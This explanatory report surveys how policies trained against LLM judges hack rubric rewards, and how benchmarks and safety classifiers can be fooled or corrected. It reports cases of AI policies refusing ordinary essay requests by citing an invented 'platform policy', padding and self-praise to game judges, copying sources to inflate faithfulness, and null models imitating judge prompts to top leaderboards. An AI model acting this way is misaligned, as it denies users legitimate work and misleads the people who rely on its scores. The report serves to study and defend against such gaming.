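Part of that rise may come from random variation rather than new exploits. When a policy stops improving, small random changes in its answers still flip some criteria from unmet to met. If those flips are wrongly credited more often than real improvements are, the exploitation rate rises even though the policy has learned nothing new. The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel's members, scoring 80.2 (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect) against their 79.7 to 80.9. GPT-4o-mini scored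 76.3. Some credits that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct, although this is less likely because all three panel judges had to reject a credit.

Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, support the main result. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge still produced a better model than the original on this test, but the judge kept rewarding the policy after its performance had started to decline.

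### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share of wrong credits | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives the dose and how often to take it | Only the dose |
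| Crediting something left unstated | 34.6% | States that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy | Advice to see a doctor when pregnant |
| Accepting a related point | 29.4% | Names iron deficiency as the cause | A general discussion of anaemia |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of error less often. Some of the similarity may come from having one model explain all the errors.

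The judges' prompt already included an instruction to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements would probably prevent more of the first kind of error than repeating that instruction, though the team didn't test this. Splitting them wouldn't prevent the other two kinds.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so the team also devised a signal that needs no judge. It measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric. For each of 300 prompts, the policy writes ten answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it:

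gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy writes nearly the same answers with or without the rubric.

The signal is useful because the answers written with the rubric are good from the start. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical rubric, about twice the best score that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without the rubric. These guided answers stayed good throughout training, so the gap measures progress towards a fairly fixed target.

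Across the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop earlier. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in panel reward across three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. Stopping late therefore lost little in these runs, and stopping at the gap's peak would mainly have saved computing time.

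### What the rubric leaves out

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that rubric. To check for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the final medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. With ties excluded, the counts in the paper's appendix give 86.3% and 82.2%.

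The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This is probably because the rubrics mostly reward adding content. Of the total weight in 12,956 criteria, 90.2% was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

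During training, the share of presence criteria that the panel considered met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims and more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of incorrect ones. So the policy may have made more factual errors simply because it said more.

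These correlations don't prove that the weights caused the decline. The judges without the rubric also weren't neutral. Their prompt listed conciseness and relevance among the qualities to rate and included an instruction to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong, which favours the original model's short answers. The panel's agreement with experts was measured on single criteria, not on which of two complete answers is better. On HealthBench, where avoidance criteria make up 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

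A better judge still reduced the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 points under GPT-4o-mini to 0.95 under GPT-OSS-120B in the medical runs, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But accurate grading can't make up for criteria that are missing or have too little weight, so the rubric and the judge need separate tests. Comparing judgments made with and without the rubric is an easy way to test the rubric, provided that people read some of the answers on which the judgments disagree.

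### Reasoning judges and an invented rule

Some judges write a long chain of reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this makes them safer to train against. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud's team used as its strong judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these judgments to serve as training judges.

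The judges without reasoning learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning and score, then improved through reinforcement learning. The team trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The results with non-reasoning judges resembled Gao's. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. Gold scores peaked higher and fell later with larger judges, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

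With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. The researchers read answers from one of these policies, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the smaller judge, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised the refusal as correct and quoted an invented rule against writing essays of any length. The gold judge applied the rule as if it were real and gave the answer a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples, and the policy used this strategy in all of them.

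Earlier experiments had produced manipulative answers, so the judge's prompt already contained rules against them. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still didn't detect it.

The answers also earned undeservedly high scores from GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the set of difficult prompts mentioned earlier. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and behind o3 (92.4%), and 39.1% on hard prompts. Policies based on the other two models scored lower, so the exploit also depended on the starting model.

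The team then trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It added fake end-of-text markers and invented extra requirements that its own answer met and the other answer didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's. Raina's short phrases had worked poorly in pairwise comparisons, but a policy trained on such comparisons can evidently learn an attack that works.

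Mahmoud's team didn't report fake rules from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps because a refusal earns little when a rubric asks for specific facts. Their main runs were also much shorter, at about 475 steps, so an exploit that takes longer to develop might not have appeared.

### Why agreement on fixed data didn't predict this

Before training the policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 existing answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

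| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned only by trial and error | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

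Gold scores fell for policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement but rose for those trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, whose agreement was almost four points lower. A more detailed rubric improved agreement but not the outcome of training.

One reason is the weakness of judge benchmarks described earlier. The 738 answers came from ordinary models, so agreement on them gives little information about invented rules, which appear only after a policy has trained against the judge for a long time. A judge that is slightly less accurate on average can also be safer if its worst errors are harder for the policy to find.

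The reasoning judges may also have learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited those errors would fool both. This fits the results for judges that learned to reason only by trial and error, where the policies trained against them fooled the training judge but not the gold judge. Liu and colleagues instead emphasise the benefit of supervising a judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. Both could be true, but a rising gold score didn't mean better answers here. A judge that supplied the training judge's reasoning is not independent enough to serve as a gold check.

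### Criteria against padding and self-praise

The obvious fix is to add criteria that penalise known tricks. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues (2025) proposed this after policies learned to write long evaluations of their own answers. Such criteria address a gap, since very little of a typical rubric's weight goes to what an answer should avoid.

The weight of rubric criteria against padding and self-praise matters as much as their wording. Suppose a rubric has 90 points for content and 10 for avoiding padding and self-praise. If padding leads the judge to credit three more five-point criteria, the policy gains 15 points and loses at most 10, so padding still raises its score. Giving zero reward to any answer with self-praise would remove the incentive for self-praise, but good answers wrongly flagged for it would also get zero.

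The judge also has to recognise the trick. Regrading claims of compliance, as described earlier, worked on finished answers, but Liu's policy learned a new trick even though the judge's prompt included rules against manipulation. Criteria against padding are easy to add and worth including, but they can't be the only protection.

### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the shortcut less reliable by randomly dropping about 30% or 50% of each prompt's criteria at each step, keeping at least three, and calculating the reward from the rest. It uses the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, because otherwise GRPO would compare rewards based on different criteria. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method takes no extra compute.

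The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold judge, grading answers to separate test prompts every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it climbed to 72%. The table shows average gold scores between steps 400 and 600. The science scores come from ResearchQA.

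| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Most of these figures come from a single run. Only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout in medicine, was run twice. It scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the second score is no better than training without dropout. Differences of three points could therefore be chance. The gains of six to seven points for the largest policy in science are more convincing, particularly since both dropout rates produced them.

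Dropout also slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The policy peaked at 67.5% without dropout and scored 57.4% later in training with dropout. Stopping near the peak would help more than dropout, provided developers can identify the peak.

Random dropping works less well when a rubric contains redundant criteria. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together, which raised gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Another method gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers in a group. It scored 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, though this was also a single run.

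Dropout should help most against a shortcut that satisfies a few criteria, such as a template that makes any answer look organised. It probably does little against a claim that the answer meets every requirement, because such a claim can raise the score on whichever criteria remain.

### Rubrics that change during training

Updating a rubric as the policy changes can add missing criteria, which dropout can't do. Rezaei and colleagues (2025), whose work Mahmoud's team cites, derive new criteria from pairwise comparisons during training. They argue that a rubric written beforehand misses behaviour that appears later. For example, if answers begin to fill up with disclaimers, comparing them with earlier answers could lead to a criterion against unnecessary disclaimers.

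Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn of feedback loops between the rubric and the policy, criteria that drift from their original purpose, and dependence on the evaluator. If the model that writes the new criteria also favors confident self-praise, it may add a criterion that rewards such praise. The updates therefore need a check that doesn't use the same model. A fixed set of answers graded by people would show whether the latest rubric still ranks good answers above bad ones. It would also provide a constant scale, which the reward doesn't provide when the criteria change.

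### Panels of judges

A panel of judges helps if its members make different errors. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers independently, a majority will accept 2.8% and all three will accept 0.1%. If they all accept the same 10%, the panel is no better than one judge.

The evidence suggests that judges share many errors. Weak and strong judges made Mahmoud's three kinds of error in nearly equal proportions. Liu's invented rules fooled a small Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, but this result is weaker evidence because the Qwen judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and the other two both come from OpenAI. In Mahmoud's comparison with medical experts, the panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, within the range of its members' individual scores, so combining the judges didn't bring their verdicts closer to the experts'.

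Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation, so their results don't show how it would hold up as a reward. For older reward models, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues that Yang and colleagues cite. Cost is also an obstacle, because a training run needs verdicts on every answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini in Yang's experiments.

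A panel is therefore more useful for periodic checks than as the reward. Keeping it out of training also prevents the policy from learning directly from the panel's errors, though Liu's results show that an exploit can still transfer. At least one check should work differently, for example by using a program to verify facts or having a person read the answers.

### How early hacking becomes detectable

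To test detectors, researchers need to know when hacking began, which is rarely clear in ordinary training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting the bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, a fixed output format, blessing phrases and self-praise. The team rewarded each one during training on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. The ordinary score also comes from an LLM, so it is a stand-in for true quality.

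Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated its onset to the first step at which the reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The table also gives an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if successful answers contained the feature more often than failed ones. The last column gives the best detector's estimate.

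| Planted feature | Dataset | Onset step | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Specific words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Specific words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Output format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

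Within each dataset, the policy exploited features sooner when they occurred more often in successful answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task reinforces these features along with the good answers that contain them. With three runs per dataset, the pattern is only suggestive. How often a feature appeared in the policy's answers overall could also matter, since the two features it never exploited were probably rare in them.

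The hacking made the policy worse at following instructions. On IFBench, a separate test of that skill, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for one trained without a planted bias. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, with 10.5% against 8.5%.

The detector is an LLM agent that reads the training log, which contains prompts, answers, rewards and rubrics but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common it is and narrows down when it began. Its estimates of the start were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run. Hacking in that run grew so gradually that its start ranged from step 301 to 443 across the 12 threshold pairs. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six runs. Access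 to the reward didn't help them, so the comparison over time appears to matter more.

This accuracy doesn't measure how soon the agent would raise an alarm. The agent can work out when a shortcut began by using answers from late in training, which wouldn't exist yet during a live run. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms either. A fair test would show the agent the log step by step and include runs without hacking.

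Knowing when the shortcuts began still helps in planning checks. A 300-step pilot would have missed both cases of self-praise. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. Checking every 20 or 25 steps, as Yang's and Mahmoud's teams did, would allow four or five checks in those 100 steps.

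## Deciding how far to trust a benchmark scored by an LLM judge

A leaderboard usually shows one score per model, without the logs that would reveal whether the model had exploited the judge. The more often the judge credits a particular model's bad answers, the less that model's score can be trusted. In the extreme case, a model can rank first without answering any of the questions.

### Models that give every prompt the same answer

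Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with null models, which return the same text for every prompt. They used three benchmarks with GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge. The judge compares each answer with a baseline model's on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, and scores each answer from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench. One fixed text can't answer hundreds of different instructions, so the researchers assume that people would never prefer it.

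Texts that merely claimed to be accurate, complete and deserving of a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The texts that worked imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge treated parts of the answer as part of the prompt. An automated search then found extra text that strengthened the effect.

The table compares these null models with the best verified real models as of October 2024.

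| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified real model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Null model, imitated layout | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, with search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is so small that it is at most a tie, but the other two leads are large. Length control made the AlpacaEval result worse. It raised the null model's win rate because the model's text was short, as it did for the truncated GPT-4 answers described earlier.

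The researchers ran their search on instructions from a different, public dataset, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret wouldn't have stopped them. But they had to know the judge's prompt and query the judge many times.

It isn't clear whether the current versions of all three benchmarks resist this attack. A newer version with a newer judge isn't necessarily safer, since a policy trained against a reasoning judge later earned undeserved scores on Arena-Hard-V2. The best evidence of a fix would be a null-model test of the current judge and prompt, published by the benchmark's owner.

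### Correcting a score for judge errors

Ordinary judge errors are easier to deal with, because anyone who knows how often they occur can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The answers a judge accepts include correct ones and wrong ones, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

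Solving for the true rate gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The true share of correct answers is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 59%. The published score is nearly right because the two kinds of error almost cancel out.

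Suppose the judge accepts 40% of another model's wrong answers, perhaps because they are more persuasive. The judge's specificity for that model is then 0.60, and the same observed 60% corresponds to a true rate of 0.20 / 0.55, or 36%. The table shows how the judge scores 1,000 answers from each model.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 588 | 364 |
| Correct answers accepted | 559 | 345 |
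| Wrong answers accepted | 41 | 255 |
| Published score | 60% | 60% |

If the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model, the correction changes the scores but not their order. Rankings go wrong when the error rates differ between models, so each model's error rates must be estimated from its own answers.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, shows how much judges can differ on the same answers. A Claude Haiku model put the rate of unsupported claims at 0.25 for its own answers and 0.26 for a Llama model's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, put the rates at 0.56 and 0.41. If Sonnet is right, Haiku missed at least 55% of the unsupported claims in its own answers and at least 37% of those in Llama's. Haiku may have missed more in its own answers because it favours its own writing or because the two models write differently, and the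 study can't separate these explanations.

Error rates measured on other models' answers are useless for correcting a null model's score. The formula also works for comparisons if a deserved win counts as a correct answer and a deserved loss as a wrong one. Zheng and colleagues' best null model won 84.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons when each counted as a full win or loss. With the sensitivity and specificity from the first example, the formula would raise this to 87%. But the null model deserved no wins, so the judge's specificity for it was 0.16, and with that value the formula gives a corrected win rate of zero.

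Readers who know only a judge's overall error rates can still test how fragile a lead is. They can calculate how often the judge would have to accept the leader's wrong answers for the lead to disappear:

break-even FPR = (leader's observed rate − sensitivity × rival's true rate) / (1 − rival's true rate)

If the rival is the first model above and the leader has a published score of 62%, the lead disappears when the judge accepts 15% of the leader's wrong answers instead of 10%. If the leader's published score is 70%, the judge would have to accept 34% of its wrong answers to erase the lead. Judge error could easily explain the small lead, but it would explain the larger one only if the judge's error rates differed greatly between the two models.

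### Using a small number of human labels

Measuring the judge's error rates for each model requires people to label some of that model's answers, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose people label 50 of the second model's wrong answers and find that the judge accepted 20 of them. The corrected score is then 36%, with a margin of about 16 percentage points either way from the uncertainty in that rate alone. With 200 labeled wrong answers, the margin would be about 8 points.

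*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that makes better use of the labels. People label a small sample of one model's answers, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the judge's error rates from the small sample, then treats those estimates as exact. The new method estimates the true rate and both error rates together, choosing the combination that makes all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. For answers without a human label, it uses the equation above for the observed rate.

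The method restricts each error rate to its 75% credible interval, calculated from the labelled sample, to avoid implausible rates that happen to fit the data. If the judge accepted 20 of 50 wrong answers, for example, the method keeps the false-positive rate between about 33% and 48%. The range narrows as people label more answers.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks, including estimating how often Alpaca-7B gives unsafe answers, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. It lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Another version groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates separately in each group. With few labels, this version lowered squared error by about 30% compared with the best existing method, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

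The gain is worthwhile, but the method still needs labels from every model. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model, so error rates measured on one model's answers can't safely be used to set bounds for another model. The researchers also analysed a simplified version that fixes the error rates in advance. If those rates are wrong, more data doesn't remove the resulting bias. The method handles only yes-or-no verdicts and would need to be extended for graded scores.

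The model's accuracy determines which of the judge's error rates most needs labels. If 95% of the model's answers are correct, a mistake in the estimated sensitivity changes the corrected score 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the estimated specificity. If only 5% are correct, the ratio is reversed.

### Answers that copy their sources

A perfectly corrected score can still measure the wrong thing. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using documents that a search has found. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating such systems, measures faithfulness by splitting an answer into statements and checking each against the documents:

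faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

The measure often agrees well with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports 96% agreement with human annotations of Romanian answers, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 on 50 answers. But a document always supports a sentence copied from it, even when the sentence doesn't answer the question.

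In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained RAG models with GRPO and a related method, using word-based measures as stand-ins for what LLM judges score when they have no reference answers. Some policies learned to copy heavily from the source text. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, policies trained with the standard setup averaged 21% accuracy, compared with 51% for the untrained models. Across 12 retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A judge without reference answers would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

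Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself, so the 21% includes responses with no stated answer as well as wrong ones. Copying does the most damage when it replaces the answer. When a policy stated its answer before copying, the answer remained in the response and the copied text only added clutter.

Penalising bad formatting, a common fix, made the copying worse. In a controlled comparison over six random seeds, the penalty raised the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when the output was only cleaned up. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) also finds that common defences move the exploit elsewhere instead of removing it. It proposes a reward that applies to individual sentences and never reinforces copied or empty ones.

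Faithfulness scoring can also penalise good answers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* used questions that the supplied documents only partly covered, so answering honestly meant saying what was missing. RAGAS gave less than full marks to all 20 answers it scored, including the five that the study's author judged free of unsupported claims. It counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

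Two measures can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders even when both are calculated correctly. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a report from a team in a scientific question-answering competition, GPT-5.5 generally led the official leaderboard but scored only 0.417 on citation faithfulness, while the team's own system scored 0.758. The team concludes that the leaderboard may reward answers with unsupported citations. However, an answer from the model's own knowledge can be correct even if the cited documents don't support it, and the team had an interest in the measure on which its system did well.

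### Scores that are missing

Nagori also found that the faithfulness measure returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the untrained models on the same questions. An average over the remaining answers can look excellent even though it leaves out about a third of the output.

Suppose RAGAS returns scores for only 65 of 100 answers from a policy that copies, averaging 0.95, and for 95 of 100 answers from another model, averaging 0.90. The published averages put the copying policy ahead. But its average over all 100 answers would be 0.62 if the missing scores were all zero and 0.97 if they were all one. Under the same assumptions, the other model's average would be between 0.86 and 0.91. These ranges overlap, so the scores don't show which model is better.

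How often scores are missing depends on the judge and the material. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) counts judge outputs that had no usable score because they were unreadable, cut off, empty or refusals. When judges scored texts one at a time, the share of such outputs was about 0% for Gemma4-12B and 40% for Llama-3.2-3B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 4% in English and 80% in Bengali.

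Even a low rate of missing scores can affect many responses. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), Gemma-4-31B left out 1.6% of its scores, but 10.4% of responses were missing at least one. Scores were missing more often for longer prompts, so dropping incompletely scored responses would bias the results towards shorter prompts.

Evaluation software can count an unreadable verdict as an error instead of dropping it, as *AuditKIT* (2026) does for its RAG measures. This stops a model from raising its average by producing answers that the judge can't score. But the judge may have caused the failure, so the leaderboard should also publish the share of missing scores for each model.

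### Safety classifiers near chance

Judge errors can also exaggerate how often attacks on a model succeed. Researchers test a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts meant to make it answer harmful requests. An LLM judge decides whether each answer is harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of requests that get an answer judged harmful. A false positive here is a harmless answer that the judge calls harmful, so a failed attack is counted as a success.

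*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers used five attack methods and 100 harmful requests to get answers from four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some attacks distort a model's output, making it unlike the text that developers use to train and test the judges.

On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges averaged about 57% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

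Distorted text can't fully explain the errors, because Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests, which use no special attack text, were among its hardest to judge. One judge was right on only 45% of them, compared with 58% of a larger Gemma model's answers to direct requests. The error rates depended on the combination of model and attack, so a single correction for the whole benchmark wouldn't work here.

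These near-chance figures apply to the answers that decide whether an attack counts as successful, not to all answers. People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, on which the four judges would probably have done much better.

According to the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but the counts fit its statement that the lowest harm ratings were the most common. If the counts are right, more than three quarters of StrongREJECT's harmful verdicts in this sample were false positives. People also counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even when its instructions wouldn't work, so the share of answers that would help an attacker may be even smaller.

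### Why repeated attempts inflate the success rate

The attack most affected was Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes. The attack counts as a success if the judge calls any of the answers harmful, so even a rare error becomes almost certain to occur. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99.99% after 10,000.

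The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirmed. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Someone using the uncorrected rates to choose which attack to defend against would have picked the least successful one.

Multiplying by precision ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. The full calculation is:

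true rate = observed rate × precision + (1 − observed rate) × share of rejected answers that deserved acceptance

People labelled none of the answers that StrongREJECT rejected, so the last term is unknown and the corrected rate may be too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help either, because it needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Even if these were known, the formula would divide by only 0.14 for a judge with 57% accuracy on balanced data, which would magnify any sampling error about seven times.

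The paper recommends collecting several answers that the judge calls harmful for each request, instead of stopping at the first. If each had an independent 22% chance of actually being harmful, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of ten was. But the judge's errors on the same request are probably related, so all ten answers may reflect the same mistake. Having a person read some of them is safer.

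Adding more judges did not reliably fix the problem. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. Three of the four judges were each right only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that the other three all got wrong, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

The researchers also built a smaller benchmark from the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, and this raised average accuracy to 70%. Choosing requests by measured accuracy partly selects lucky results, so judges may be less accurate on new answers. A benchmark limited to such requests may also leave out subtler kinds of harm.

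### What benchmark owners do about it

Length control, as on AlpacaEval, is the most visible adjustment and can reduce the advantage of long answers. Style control can also reduce the advantage of heavy formatting. Neither adjustment measures whether an answer is correct.

Another approach is to combine several measures. According to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a report from a team in a RAG competition, evaluation now covers the factual completeness and source attribution of answers as well as the relevance of documents. A system that copies its sources might do well on attribution but lose points for completeness if the copied text leaves out important facts.

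Owners can also build the judge around human labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces a leaderboard that compares how faithful models' answers are to their source documents. Its LLM judge, FaithJudge, draws on a pool of errors that people have marked. This helps most with errors like those in the pool, so the owner has to keep adding labels as models change and make new kinds of error.

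Secret judges are harder to attack than public ones. Zheng and colleagues' texts had to imitate the judge's prompt, so hiding the prompt and limiting queries would have made such texts harder to find. Secrecy protects less against exploits that transfer between judges, as the invented rules described earlier did. It also prevents outsiders from measuring the judge's error rates. Giving independent auditors access would partly solve this problem.

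Companies that monitor their own products can check a judge more easily, because they can test it on known failures at any time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, did this with 21 automatic evaluators. Only 0.6% of the evaluators' flags pointed to real problems. The team chose a suitable model for each evaluator, softened the rubrics and raised a flag only when repeated runs all agreed on a failure. The share of correct flags rose to 49%.

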